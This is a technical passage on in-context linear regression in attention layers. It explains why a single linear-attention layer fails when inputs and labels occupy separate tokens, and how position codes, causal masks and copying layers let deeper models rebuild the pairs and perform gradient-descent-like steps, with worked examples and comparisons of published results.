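Zero can also be a real label. With the true weights (2, −1), the input (1, 2) has the label 2 − 2 = 0. As a context example, the token (1, 2, 0) is informative, because it requires w_1 + 2w_2 = 0. As a query, the same token asks for an answer. Nothing in its entries distinguishes the two cases, so the difference has to come from a mask or a position code. (With continuous random labels, an exact zero almost never occurs, but values close to zero are common.)

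In *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) study what happens when context examples also lack labels. They use a classification task with labels +1 and −1, so a zero can only mean that the label is missing. Each input is its class label times a hidden unit vector μ, plus noise, and μ changes with every prompt. They reveal each context label with probability p and mask the query's label.

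A single linear-attention layer gains nothing from the unlabelled examples. Li and colleagues prove that the best such layer classifies the query by the sign of its dot product with the average of y_i x_i over the labelled examples. In their experiments with about 10 labelled examples, adding even 10,000 unlabelled ones made no difference.

The block structure of G explains this. A token with a zero label adds nothing to Σ y_i x_i and contributes only to Σ x_i x_iᵀ. That block contains information about the task, since the inputs vary most along the line through μ. But it is the same for μ and −μ, so it can't determine on its own which direction along the line belongs to which class. The model would have to multiply it by Σ y_i x_i, which takes a second layer.

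With X and y as before and zeros for the missing labels, several layers can build estimates of the form

```
μ̂ = a_0 Xᵀy + a_1 (XᵀX) Xᵀy + a_2 (XᵀX)² Xᵀy + ...
```

The highest power can grow as fast as 3^L in the number of layers L, because each layer multiplies three copies of its input together. Li and colleagues interpret each extra factor of XᵀX as a round of pseudo-labelling, in which a model labels the unlabelled examples with its own predictions and then learns from them.

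For example, take one labelled input (1, 1) with label +1 and two unlabelled inputs, (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The first estimate of μ is Xᵀy = (1, 1). Its dot products with the three inputs are 2, 2 and −2, and the layer can write these numbers into the label slots. Using them as labels gives

```
2·(1, 1) + 2·(2, 0) − 2·(−2, 0) = (10, 2)
```

The estimate has turned toward the horizontal axis, along which the unlabelled points lie. So the empty label slots have held predictions for the context examples, as they do for the query.

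Gradient descent builds the same kind of sum with a different sign. Two steps from zero weights give

```
w = (2η/n) Xᵀy − (η/n)² (XᵀX) Xᵀy
```

Here the second coefficient is negative, which pulls the predictions for zero-label tokens back toward zero. With a positive coefficient, the model treats the same tokens as unlabelled and reinforces its predictions for them. So from the second layer on, the trained weights determine whether the model treats a zero as an actual label or as a missing one.

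These gains depend on the classification task, in which the inputs themselves contain information about μ. In the linear regression task, w is independent of the inputs, so unlabelled examples can only help the model estimate how the inputs are distributed.

### Why stacked tokens favour a final-query loss

The query is also the only stacked token that a researcher can use to train predictions directly. The residual connection carries the label in every other token to the output, so a layer that adds nothing would predict all of them perfectly. Anwar and colleagues write the final-query loss as follows for B training prompts, where f(E_τ) is the model's output for prompt τ:

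```
L_final = (1/2B) Σ_τ ( f(E_τ)[label slot, token N+1] − y_τ,query )²
```

In the interleaved format, every input token (x_i, 0) is a zero-label query in its own right, and the causal mask hides the label that follows it. For the every-position loss, Anwar and colleagues average the errors at all these tokens except the first:

```
L_every = (1/2B) Σ_τ (1/N) Σ_i ( f_mask(E_τ)[label slot, token 2i+1] − y_τ,i+1 )²
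```

The inner sum runs from i = 1 to N, and y_τ,N+1 is the query's label. Token 2i + 1 contains x_{i+1}, so the model predicts each label from the i pairs before it. In the running example, L_final scores only the prediction of −1 for the query, while L_every also scores the prediction of y_2 = 1 from the first pair alone.

Stacked prompts can approximate this if the researcher truncates a copy of each prompt after every example and appends the next input with a zero label. That turns one prompt into N, whereas a model with a causal mask makes all N predictions in a single pass.

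The two losses also reward different behaviour. With the 20 dimensions and 40 examples of Anwar and colleagues, 19 of the 40 predictions in L_every come from too few pairs to determine the weights, whereas L_final would score only the prediction from all 40. For a plain gradient step on n examples with standard normal inputs in d dimensions, the best step size is n/(n + d + 1). In 20 dimensions, this rises from about 0.05 with one example to 0.66 with 40. Training on a final-query loss at a fixed prompt length can fit the layer's step size to that length, but with an every-position loss, a layer with a single step size must compromise between lengths.

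## Why does one linear-attention layer fail when inputs and labels are separate tokens?

If each example takes up two tokens, a single linear-attention layer cannot compute the sum Σ y_i x_i, so it can do no better on the regression task than predict zero for every query. The proof uses only the definition of the layer.

### The cross block is zero

A linear-attention layer draws on the examples only through G, the sum of all e_i e_iᵀ.

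In the interleaved format, a token contains either an input or a label, and zeros elsewhere. The product of (x_i, 0) with itself has nonzero entries only in the upper left block, and the product of (0, y_i) with itself only in the lower right corner. Leaving out the query's own contribution, which belongs to the upper left block, the sum is

```
G = [ Σ x_i x_iᵀ    0      ]
    [ 0             Σ y_i² ]
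```

In the stacked format, the off-diagonal blocks contained Σ y_i x_i. Here they are zero for any data. The running example gives

```
    [ 2 1 0 ]
G = [ 1 1 0 ]
    [ 0 0 5 ]
```

with 5 = 2² + 1². Swapping the two labels leaves the input block as it was, and the label block is now 1² + 2², which is still 5. The layer therefore returns the same prediction for both prompts, although the least-squares answer changes from −1 to 1.

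Without information about order, a transformer of any depth fails this swap test. The zero block imposes a further restriction on a single layer. Let (a, b) again be the last row of P W_V, B the upper d × d block of W_Kᵀ W_Q, and cᵀ the first d entries of its last row. Then

```
prediction = (1/n) [ aᵀ (Σ x_i x_iᵀ + x_query x_queryᵀ) B x_query
                     + b (Σ y_i²) (c·x_query) ]
```

The prediction depends on the labels only through their squares, so reversing the sign of every label doesn't change the prediction, but it does reverse the sign of the correct answer. If the correct answers t and −t are equally likely, a prediction g has an average squared error of g² + t², which is smallest when g = 0.

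Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain the failure with the same sign reversal in *Benefits of Transformer*, an early version of *Theoretical Understanding of In-Context Learning in Shallow Transformers with Unstructured Data*. They present the reversal as an approximation for long prompts, but for linear attention it is exact at any length.

### Position codes do not create the missing product

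Position codes let the layer distinguish the two swapped prompts. If each token also carries a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the token's position, G gains additional blocks, including one that lists the labels in order and one that lists the inputs in order. A layer with suitable weights can then return, for instance, y_2 − y_1. In the running example, this is −1 before the swap and 1 after it, and both answers are correct.

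The weights −1 on y_1 and +1 on y_2 give the correct answer only because x_query equals x_2 − x_1. If the two inputs swapped places and the labels did not, the correct answer would be y_1 − y_2. The layer would still return y_2 − y_1, because it can weight a label by its position but not by the input paired with it.

The general form of the output shows why. Let r be the row of P W_V that writes to the label slot, and let M = W_Kᵀ W_Q. The prediction is a sum over tokens:

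```
prediction = (1/n) Σ_t (r·e_t) (e_tᵀ M e_query)
```

Each term involves one context token and the query. Since no token contains both x_i and y_i, the sum splits into

```
prediction = Σ_i F_i(x_i, x_query) + Σ_i H_i(y_i, x_query)
```

plus a term that depends on the query alone. The functions F_i and H_i can differ from one position to the next, but no term contains a product of x_i and y_i. A gradient step consists entirely of such products, y_i (x_i·x_query). The two ordered lists in G contain everything needed to form them, but the layer would have to multiply one list by the other, and for a given query its output is only a weighted sum of the entries of G.

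A layer of this form can't achieve a lower average squared error than always predicting zero, provided that w and the inputs are drawn independently and each vector is as likely as its negative. The terms F_i contain no information about w. A label y_i = w·x_i stays the same if w and x_i both change sign, so a label without its input is equally compatible with w and −w. Every term in the layer's prediction is therefore uncorrelated with the correct answer w·x_query and can only increase the average squared error.

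More attention heads don't help, because their combined output is a sum of the same kind. If the inputs had a nonzero mean μ instead of zero mean, the average label would approach w·μ, and the layer could learn something about w, but only in the direction of μ. A feed-forward network after the attention step could also multiply entries, but the attention step would first have to put each input and label in its own slot in the query's token, which would take 180 numbers for 30 examples in 5 dimensions.

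### Softmax attention is a partial exception

With softmax attention, the prediction is a weighted average of the entries in the label slots. Xing and colleagues point out that when inputs and labels are separate tokens, the useful weights are on the input tokens, whose label slots contain zeros. These weights can reflect how similar x_i is to x_query, but the label y_i is in a different token, whose score can't depend on x_i.

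Guo, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, make a similar argument for attention with a normalised ReLU and call it heuristic. Neither argument can become an exact proof for softmax, because the softmax divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

```
prediction = Σ_t exp(s_t) v_t / Σ_t exp(s_t)
```

Here s_t is the score of token t, and v_t is its value in the label slot. The numerator and denominator are sums over single tokens, but their ratio is not such a sum. An input token with value zero still changes the denominator, which rescales every label.

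With position codes, a layer can exploit this. Suppose one head attends only to the two tokens of pair i, and the input's score exceeds the label's by γ(x_i·x_query). The head returns

```
y_i / (1 + exp(γ x_i·x_query))  ≈  y_i/2 − (γ/4) y_i (x_i·x_query)
```

for small γ. The second term is the missing product, and one further head that averages the labels can cancel the y_i/2. For the second pair of the running example and γ = 0.1, the head returns 0.475. Subtracting 0.5 and multiplying by −40 gives almost exactly 1, which is y_2 (x_2·x_query). So one softmax layer with a head for every example, plus one, could approximate a gradient step. A head that covers many pairs would multiply each label by the inputs of all of them.

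Theorem 1 in the later version of Xing and colleagues' paper covers softmax attention without position codes, for a restricted key-query matrix. Here the label tokens contribute terms y_i exp(y_i β), where β depends on the query. Flipping the labels' signs changes these terms, so the argument from linear attention fails for short prompts. In a long prompt, the labels are spread symmetrically around zero, so the sum of these terms is nearly the same for w and −w, with a relative difference that shrinks as 1/√n. In this limit, the best prediction is again zero, with or without a causal mask.

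A single trained layer also fails under less restrictive conditions. As a control in another experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on interleaved linear regression in 20 dimensions. Its test error was about 1.01, which they call trivial. When they instead trained a single layer in front of the frozen upper eight layers of an already trained transformer, the combination came close to the best possible error, so one layer could prepare the data for later layers even though it couldn't do the regression by itself.

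### One layer against two in training

Xing and colleagues started from the code of Garg and colleagues and varied each part of the architecture separately. They drew the inputs from N(0, I) and the true weights from N(0, I/d), without noise, so a model that always predicts zero has an average error of 1. Most prompts had 30 examples in 5 dimensions. The basic model had 8 heads and represented each token as a 64-dimensional embedding. They trained until the error stopped changing, which took between 50,000 and 500,000 steps, and tested on 1,280 prompts.

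All models used softmax attention and an every-position loss, which here included the prediction for the first input.

| Attention layers | Causal mask | Position codes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | with or without | with or without | fails |
| Two | no | no | fails |
| Two | no | yes | fails |
| Two | yes | no | error falls quickly as examples are added |
| Two | yes | yes | error falls much further |

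In the failed runs, the error was often slightly below 1. Xing and colleagues give two possible reasons: their theory assumes many examples, and without a mask some information leaks from later tokens.

The models in the third row of the table fail because they learn to copy labels from later tokens. Computing the loss only on the final query would remove that shortcut, since that query's label isn't in the prompt. The row therefore doesn't show that position codes are useless without a mask.

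### How a mask supplies order

The query is the last token, so it draws on the whole prompt with or without a causal mask, and the mask can't help a single layer with the query. In a deeper model, the mask matters because it changes what the earlier tokens contain when they reach the second layer.

Theorem 2 of Xing and colleagues uses an extremely simple first layer. Its key and query matrices are zero, so all scores are equal and each token receives the plain average of itself and everything before it. In the running example, the tokens become

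```
first coordinate     2     0.5    1.67   0.5    0.4
second coordinate    0     0      1.33   0.25   1.4
label                0     3      0.67   1.75   0.6
```

Most of these tokens contain both input and label entries, so the cross block is no longer zero. Swapping the labels changes the bottom row to 0, 1.5, 0.33, 2.75, 0.6, because y_1 enters four averages and y_2 only two. The cross block changes from about (3.73, 2.17) to (2.92, 1.97), so a second layer can distinguish the two prompts. Neither vector is close to the correct sums, (3, 1) and (3, 2), because the averages in such a short prompt mix all the tokens together. Without the mask, the first layer adds the same average to every token, so the order of the examples does not affect the result.

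The second layer can be linear. Its prediction for a long prompt is

```
(1/log n) x_queryᵀ [ Σ_i (1/i − 1/(2n)) x_i x_iᵀ ] w  +  ε/log n
```

The weights in the square brackets add up to roughly log n, and each x_i x_iᵀ averages to the identity, so the first term approaches w·x_query. The remainder ε consists of products of labels with the wrong inputs, and there are many of these because the token for y_i contains equal shares of all the inputs up to x_i. These products average to zero, but slowly, and the theorem's bound on the squared error shrinks in proportion to d/log n.

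For 30 examples in 5 dimensions, d/log n is about 1.5, which is worse than predicting zero. Reducing it to 0.1 would take around 5 × 10²¹ examples. The theorem proves that a mask can be enough in principle, but it doesn't explain why the trained models did well with 30 examples.

There is better evidence that the first layer computes averages. In a trained model without position codes, Xing and colleagues found nearly equal attention scores across each row of the first layer, while the second layer's high scores were mostly on the label tokens. They also trained a model with the first layer's keys and queries fixed at zero, and its error was only slightly different. The trained second layer presumably uses these averages better than the construction's second layer does.

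### Position codes, width and heads

Position codes let the first layer match a label to its own input. In Theorem 3 of Xing and colleagues, both tokens of a pair have the same code, the codes of different pairs are orthogonal, and all the codes are large enough to outweigh the data in the attention scores. With a causal mask, each label token then puts almost half its attention on its input, almost half on itself and very little on the rest.

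But at most d codes can be orthogonal in d dimensions. Theorem 4 covers codes of limited length in much longer prompts, where the combined contribution of the other tokens far outweighs the partner's. A wider embedding restores the match (Theorem 5). Theorem 6 shows that a linear second layer can then predict from the matched tokens with a squared error of order d/n, and d/n is 0.17 for 30 examples in 5 dimensions. One plain gradient step on stacked tokens has the same dependence on n. Its error relative to predicting zero is (d + 1)/(n + d + 1), which is also 0.17 here. Once each pair is in the same token, the split format therefore has little disadvantage beyond needing the extra layer.

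The experiments with different widths fit this account. With 30 examples, the test loss was 0.39 with a 12-dimensional embedding and 0.19 with a 64-dimensional one. Only the wider model has enough dimensions for 31 orthogonal codes. With 42 examples, the narrow model's loss fell to 0.23, still above the wide model's loss with 30. However, the narrow model's loss varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.19 at 30 examples.

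Learned codes worked better than the usual sines and cosines, and both beat having no codes, though the sines and cosines needed a suitable frequency setting. With a poor setting, some runs did worse than models without codes. Learned codes also shifted attention toward later examples, which corrects a weakness of plain averaging. In the construction of Theorem 2 with n = 30, the first example has 59 times the weight of the last, so the prediction depends heavily on a few inputs.

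Several heads did better than one if the embedding was wide enough. Each head works in its own share of the embedding, and Xing and colleagues suggest that this share must be larger than d, the length of each input. With 64 dimensions and 8 heads, each head gets 8 dimensions, which is enough for inputs of length 5.

These comparisons used new random prompts at every training step. When training used a fixed set of prompts instead, a wider embedding worsened predictions on new prompts, while learned position codes improved them, especially when the set was large.

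### What a model needs to recover the pairs

A linear-attention model that reads interleaved tokens needs two things:

- A second attention layer. The first has to bring inputs and labels into the same tokens before another can use their products.
- A source of order. A causal mask is enough in principle but blurs the match between labels and inputs. Position codes can make the match exact, as in the copying layer that von Oswald and colleagues construct.

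## How does a copying layer rebuild the pairs?

A copying layer moves each label into its input's token, or each input into its label's token. Von Oswald and colleagues give explicit weights for such a layer in their Proposition 3.

### The weights of Proposition 3

Token j ends with a position code p_j, which has a 1 in place j and zeros elsewhere. In the running example, each token therefore has three data entries followed by five code entries.

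Let F be the matrix that turns each code into the next one, so that F p_j = p_{j+1}. Its transpose Fᵀ goes one step back. There is no sixth code, so F p_5 = 0. The weights are

```
W_K = [ 0  0 ]    W_Q = [ 0  0 ]    W_V = [ 0    0  ]    P = n I
      [ 0  I ]          [ 0  F ]          [ J   −Fᵀ ]
```

where J writes the three data entries into the first three code slots. (von Oswald and colleagues pad the data to the length of the code instead, so their J is the identity.) The matrix P only cancels the factor 1/n in the attention formula.

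Each token's key is its own code, and its query is the next token's code. The score k_i·q_j is therefore 1 for i = j + 1 and 0 for every other token, regardless of the data. In the code slots, the value of token j + 1 holds that token's data minus p_j, the code of token j. When the layer adds this value to token j, p_j cancels and the data from token j + 1 remains in those slots.

The appendix has F in W_V where the weights above have Fᵀ. This is presumably a misprint, because with F the value would subtract p_{j+2} and leave the token's own code in place.

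The running example changes as follows:

```
                          before             after
first coordinate          1  0  1  0  0      1  0  1  0  0
second coordinate         0  0  1  0  1      0  0  1  0  1
label                     0  2  0  1  0      0  2  0  1  0
code 1 → copied first     1  0  0  0  0      0  1  0  0  0
code 2 → copied second    0  1  0  0  0      0  1  0  1  0
code 3 → copied label     0  0  1  0  0      2  0  1  0  0
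code 4                    0  0  0  1  0      0  0  0  0  0
code 5                    0  0  0  0  1      0  0  0  0  1
```

In the rows for the two coordinates and the copied label, the first, third and fifth tokens are now (1, 0, 2), (1, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0), which together form the stacked prompt. The other two tokens are zero in these rows, so a second layer that uses only these rows computes the sum (3, 1) and the one-step prediction η/2.

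Copying only multiplies the data in a token by the position code in the same token, so a single linear-attention layer can do it even though the layer can't multiply a label by an input from another token. Overwriting the codes is harmless because regression ignores the order of the examples. The main drawback is size. A prompt with 40 examples needs 81 extra entries in every token, and the layer can't handle a longer prompt than its codes allow.

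Proposition 3 also covers softmax attention, where the copy is only approximate. In a five-token prompt, a score of 1 for the next token and 0 for the others would give the next token 40% of the attention. Multiplying the scores by 10 raises its share to 99.98%. The two kinds of attention may also differ in how they learn the shift. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) finds that, as training data grows, a single layer trained only to copy the previous token develops the copying pattern abruptly with softmax attention and gradually with linear attention.

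### Mismatched pairs and the last token

The second and fourth tokens have also copied their neighbours, so the second now contains the label y_1 and the input x_2, and the fourth contains y_2 and x_query. These pairs are harmless in the layout above because labels have their own slot, which the next layer can ignore.

In von Oswald and colleagues' layout, however, a label shares its slot with the last input coordinate. The running example's data would then be (1, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 1). After copying, the next layer would take the second token for an input (0, 2) with the label 1, and the fourth for an input (0, 1) with the label 1. The sum would become

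```
2·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 2) + 1·(1, 1) + 1·(0, 1) = (3, 4)
```

instead of (3, 1), and the prediction would be 2η instead of η/2.

Von Oswald and colleagues suggest clearing these tokens with a second attention head. The first head copies only for tokens at input positions. The second acts only at label positions, where each token attends to itself and subtracts its own contents. Regression with the shared-slot layout therefore needs two heads, although Proposition 3 is stated for one. Von Oswald and colleagues note that the extra pairs are desirable in ordinary text, because any two neighbouring words can serve as an input and its output.

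The last token has no successor to copy from, so with linear attention it keeps its code. In the table above, the leftover 1 is in a row that the next layer doesn't use. If the label slot came last, as in von Oswald and colleagues' layout, the 1 would end up in the query's label slot, which should start at zero. With softmax, a token whose scores are all equal receives the average of all the values, which also leaves unwanted numbers in the slot. A blank token at the end of the prompt solves both problems, because the query can then copy zeros from it.

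### Copying forward under a causal mask

The construction moves each label back to an earlier token. A causal mask rules this out, because x_i's token can't draw on y_i's. The input has to move forward into the label's token instead, which only requires swapping the two shifts: Fᵀ goes into W_Q and F into W_V. The running example then becomes

```
first coordinate           1  0  1  0  0
second coordinate          0  0  1  0  1
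label                      0  2  0  1  0
copied first coordinate    1  1  0  1  0
copied second coordinate   0  0  0  1  0
copied label               0  0  2  0  1
```

The second and fourth tokens now contain the complete pairs. The first token has no predecessor and keeps its code, so its first copied slot contains a 1. The query has copied y_2, so the next layer must use the original label slot, where the query still has a zero, rather than the copied labels.

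| | Label copied back | Input copied forward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete pair is in | the input's token | the label's token |
| Possible under a causal mask | no | yes |
| Keys for the gradient step come from | the original input slots | the copied input slots |
| Values come from | the copied label slot | the original label slot |
| Query vector comes from | the original input slots | the original input slots |
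| Token that keeps its position code | the last | the first |

With the weights in the right-hand column, the second layer again predicts η/2. But a third layer couldn't continue the descent, because the label tokens have nothing in their original input slots. Their queries are therefore zero, and their labels never turn into residuals. The second layer can avoid this by adding the original and copied input slots to form the query vector, with a blank token at the start of the prompt to remove the leftover code.

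The mask also causes an error when several gradient steps follow, because the token for y_1 can't use the second example and its residual reflects only part of the data. With η = 1 in the running example, the residuals after one step are 1 and −1, compared with 0.5 and −1 without a mask. The masked predictions for the query are 0.5, 0, −0.25 and −0.375 after one to four steps. Adding layers doesn't remove the error, because the masked predictions settle at −0.5, while the unmasked ones approach the correct value of −1.

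von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, describe stacked masked layers of this kind as a biased algorithm that they expect to be slower than gradient descent. They study sequences in which each element s_t is a linear function of the one before, so s_{t−1} is the input and s_t the label. Their tokens have the form (Φ_0 s_t, s_t, s_{t−1}), where Φ_0 s_t is an initial prediction of the next element. As in the right-hand column above, keys use the earlier element and queries the current one. There are no mismatched pairs because every neighbouring pair is a valid example. To avoid the bias, they propose layers that first transform the inputs, followed by a single gradient step. With many such layers, the result approaches ridge regression.

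A construction of this kind shows that a copying layer is possible, but a theorem about the later layers still has to assume that the earlier ones have done the copying. *How do Transformers perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (2024) proves that training on ready-made tokens (0, s_t, s_{t−1}) leads the model to implement one step of gradient descent, under an assumption about the starting weights. It also shows that a two-head softmax layer can form these tokens, but calls relying on such a layer "a strong assumption".

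### Dong and colleagues' Theorem 1

Dong and colleagues include the copying in the model they analyse. They study L layers of linear attention on interleaved prompts, without a causal mask and with a blank token at the end for the answer. They argue that a two-head model with twice the width does not need this token. The one-hot codes enter only the attention scores, so the layers never overwrite them.

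They fix many of the weights at zero from the start, which leaves four matrices per layer. If the columns of X and Y are the input and label slots of all the tokens, each layer computes

```
X ← X + (1/n) A X M (XᵀC X + D)
Y ← Y + (1/n) B Y M (XᵀC X + D)
```

M prevents the other tokens from drawing on the final one. The matrix C scores tokens by the inner products of their inputs, as gradient descent requires. D adds a data-independent score for each pair of positions, as copying requires.

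The theorem assumes inputs drawn from N(0, Σ) and true weights drawn from N(0, Σ⁻¹). It concerns a restricted family of matrices:

- A and B are multiples of the identity.
- C is a multiple of Σ⁻¹.
- D has 2 × 2 blocks along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. All the examples share one block, Λ_1, while the query and the blank token have their own, Λ_2.

D can therefore move data only within a pair. By Theorem 1, the infimum of the squared gradient of the training loss over this family is zero, so the family contains weights at which the gradient is zero or arbitrarily close to zero. The gradient accounts for changes to any entry of the four matrices, including changes that would leave the family.

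To see what such weights can do, take A = B = nI, C = 0 and

```
Λ_1 = [ 0  1 ]    Λ_2 = [ −1  1 ]
      [ 1  0 ]          [  0  0 ]
```

The six tokens of the running example become

```
first coordinate     1  1  1  1  0  0
second coordinate    0  0  1  1  0  1
label                2  2  1  1  0  0
```

Both tokens of each example now contain the complete pair, so later layers count every example twice, which a smaller step size can offset. Λ_2 moves x_query to the final token. The −1 in Λ_2 clears the original query token so that later layers don't use it as an example with a false label.

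The inner products in the first layer can't change any label, because the cross block between inputs and labels is still zero, but they can transform the inputs, as in GD++. The final token receives x_query in its original form, so this layer transforms only one side of the inner products that the next layer uses. Dong and colleagues call this a "half-step". This fits their finding that the error of trained interleaved models with L layers falls between the errors of stacked models with L − 1 and L layers.

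They conclude that an L-layer model uses its first layer to join the pairs and the other L − 1 to run GD++. This is an interpretation, because the theorem gives every layer the same family of matrices and doesn't assign joining to the first. The zero cross block is the better argument for that order.

As stated, the theorem is also very weak, because a model that has learned nothing can satisfy it. If all four matrices are zero in every layer, the model predicts zero for every query. A small change to any one matrix has no effect, because the others multiply it by zero. The gradient is therefore exactly zero, and these weights belong to the family.

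The proof also shows that, for any weights in the family and any change to them, some change within the family reduces the loss at least as fast. A descent that starts from the joining construction can therefore stay in the family and reach nearly stationary points that are at least as good.

This still doesn't prove that training gets there. A nearly stationary point may be a saddle or a poor local optimum, and ordinary training starts from random weights outside the family. The fixed zeros also exclude many models from the comparison. Zhang and colleagues do show that training reaches the optimum for one stacked layer, but only from special starting weights.

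Dong and colleagues extend the result to inputs and labels that share the same slots. In their Theorem 5, each token has an empty upper half and the data in its lower half. The first layer copies each input forward into the upper half of its label's token and leaves the data in place. In the running example, the upper halves of the two label tokens become (1, 0) and (1, 1), next to the labels 2 and 1. If the upper halves of the input tokens remain empty, those tokens get a score of zero in the next layer, so a second head doesn't have to clear them.

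### Comparison with an induction head

An induction head also begins by copying the previous token. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) study it on prompts that list item–label pairs, with each item and label in its own token, and then repeat one item, whose label the model has to return. In the first layer, each label's token copies the item before it. In the second, the repeated item attends to the label token whose copied item matches it and retrieves the label.

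Up to the attention scores of the second layer, this is the regression circuit with forward copying. What differs is how the layer turns the scores into weights on the labels:

```
induction head:   Σ_i a_i y_i,   a_i = exp(β x_i·x_query) / Σ_l exp(β x_l·x_query)
gradient step:    Σ_i g_i y_i,   g_i = (η/n)(x_i·x_query)
```

For large β, the induction head puts nearly all its weight on the best match. The gradient step uses every label, and its weights can be negative. In the running example, the query (0, 1) has no exact match. Its scores are 0 and 1, so an induction head with large β returns approximately 1, the second label. No choice of β gives the correct answer of −1, because a weighted average of 2 and 1 always lies between them.

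Matching can also be partial. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), the first layer copies several preceding tokens, and the second compares them with the most recent tokens of the prompt. The construction sums an inner product for each position in the context and then pools the tokens that followed, so an earlier passage that matches only in part can still contribute to the prediction.

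von Oswald and colleagues write that an induction head could be understood as "a specific case of in-context learning by gradient descent". (In their introduction, they nevertheless say that their mechanism differs significantly from induction heads.) For a single gradient step, the claim holds exactly if three conditions are met:

- The item vectors have length one and are orthogonal to each other.
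- The step size η equals the number of examples n.
- The query's item occurs only once among the examples.

The weight g_i is then 1 for the matching item and 0 for all others, so the gradient step returns that item's label. For example, if the pairs are (1, 0) → 2 and (0, 1) → 5, it returns 5 for the query (0, 1). If an item occurs several times, the gradient step adds up its labels, while the induction head averages them.

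With random item vectors, the lookup is approximate. For 25 items in 100 dimensions with normally distributed entries, the other labels add noise about half the size of the correct label. The exponential in the softmax can suppress this noise, but a single linear gradient step can't.

Under the same three conditions, least squares also returns the matching label, because orthogonal inputs have no overlap to correct. An induction head is therefore equally a special case of least squares, so finding one in a model doesn't show which of the two algorithms the model would use on correlated inputs.

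## Do trained models learn to copy before they regress?

In the one experiment that tracked both copying and regression during training, the first layer began to copy before the loss fell to the level of a gradient descent step. Von Oswald and colleagues ran it to test whether training produces a copying layer like the one in their Proposition 3. Studies of deeper models also found copied inputs in the expected tokens, but most of this evidence shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

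### A two-layer model on alternating tokens

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a model with two attention layers and no feed-forward networks on tokens that alternated between inputs and labels. During training, they recorded the loss and the average size of the partial derivatives of the first layer's output with respect to the input tokens. If a small change to one token changes the first layer's output at another, the layer has moved information between them.

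The pattern of these derivatives distinguishes copying from averaging. A prompt with 10 examples and a query has 21 tokens. If a layer spreads its attention evenly, its output depends weakly on all of them, whereas a copying layer's output depends strongly on one neighbouring token and not on the rest.

The trained model reached the loss of one gradient step, not two, as expected if the first layer is used to join the pairs. Training took about ten times as long as with stacked tokens, and the time varied widely between random seeds. Before the loss dropped to its final level, the first layer's output at each token became sensitive to the next token and remained insensitive to the others. The token after an input holds its label, so a layer that copies labels back would show this pattern.

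In this model, the second layer probably used the copied data, although sensitivity alone doesn't show that. A linear layer can't match a gradient step without pairs in its tokens, and the first layer had combined data only from neighbouring tokens. This argument assumes that the other sensitivities were too small to matter.

### Why a linear first layer might fail to train

Von Oswald and colleagues could not train the model with two linear layers and succeeded only after putting a softmax in the first, although Proposition 3 also covers linear attention. They attribute this to softmax layers' stronger tendency to copy, but they don't test where that tendency comes from. The formulas suggest that both the position codes and the small starting weights could be obstacles.

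The positional codes in the experiments had 20 entries. That is one too few for one-hot codes in a prompt of 21 tokens, so they were probably the usual sines and cosines, at ten frequencies. A layer can turn each token's code into the code for the next position and compare the result with every token's code. The correct token then scores 10, its immediate neighbors 9.45, and the tokens two places away 8.22.

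Linear attention uses these scores directly as weights, so the layer mixes the label with the surrounding tokens in almost equal parts. Softmax attention can multiply the scores by 10 before the softmax, which gives the correct token about 99% of the attention. A linear layer could produce a sharper pattern only by balancing the frequencies so that they cancel almost everywhere except at one position.

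The starting weights may have been a larger obstacle. Von Oswald and colleagues started training from very small weights. A linear layer's update contains the matrices P, W_V, W_K and W_Q, so it has four small factors, and a useful prediction through two such layers has eight. A softmax layer with tiny keys and queries gives all tokens equal attention, so its update has only two small factors, P and W_V, and the whole model has six.

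Equal attention already helps, because the sum of several examples is also a valid example. In the running example, the inputs add up to (2, 1) and the labels to 3, which matches the true weights (2, −1), since 4 − 1 = 3. A softmax first layer gives every token a scaled version of this combined example from the first training step, so the second layer can begin to learn from it, although the query's input also enters the average and adds some noise. For standard normal inputs in ten dimensions, one gradient step on a single example removes about 8% of the error, compared with 48% for ten separate examples, so sharper copying could still reduce the error considerably.

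A toy calculation shows how much the number of factors can matter. Suppose that k equal factors start at 0.3 and that gradient descent with infinitely small steps raises their product to 1. The initial plateau then lasts for roughly

```
time ≈ (0.3^−(k−2) − 1) / (k − 2)
```

| Model | Small factors k | Plateau (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|
| One linear layer, stacked tokens | 4 | 5 |
| Softmax layer, then linear layer, separate tokens | 6 | 31 |
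| Two linear layers, separate tokens | 8 | 228 |

In the calculation, going from four factors to six makes training about six times slower, not far from the tenfold slowdown in the experiment. But the ratio depends heavily on the starting value of 0.3, and the experiments used the Adam optimiser, which enlarges small gradients. The calculation still makes it plausible that von Oswald and colleagues saw a very long plateau rather than a model that cannot learn the task.

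### Linear layers that learned to join the pairs

Dong and colleagues did succeed with linear attention throughout. They trained models with up to three layers on interleaved prompts of 5 to 30 examples and inspected the learned matrix D of position scores. With 10 examples, D is a 22 × 22 matrix, and only 44 of its 484 entries lie in the diagonal blocks of Theorem 1. The learned matrices closely matched this block pattern.

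Their set-up differs from the earlier one in almost every respect:

| | von Oswald and colleagues | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | softmax; linear failed | linear |
| Position codes | 20 entries, part of each token | one-hot, used only for attention scores |
| Trained weights per layer | full P, W_V, W_K and W_Q | the matrix D and three numbers |
| Penalty on the weights | none | on their absolute values |
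| Inputs | usually 10 dimensions | 4 dimensions |
| Labels | usually one number | four numbers |
| Reporting of runs | training time varies by seed | lowest error from 40 seeds |

Dong and colleagues constrained A, B and C to be scaled identity matrices during training, and the three numbers in the right-hand column are their multipliers. This constraint removes much of the learning problem, because inputs and labels stay in their own slots, the position codes reach every layer intact, and the model only has to learn which positions belong together.

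One-hot position codes make it easier for a linear layer to learn to copy. They give each pair of positions its own adjustable score, so the layer can copy from one token without picking up the tokens around it. The penalty pushes unneeded scores toward zero but doesn't determine which ones remain. The block pattern is therefore still a finding about training, though it comes from a model that could do little else with its position codes.

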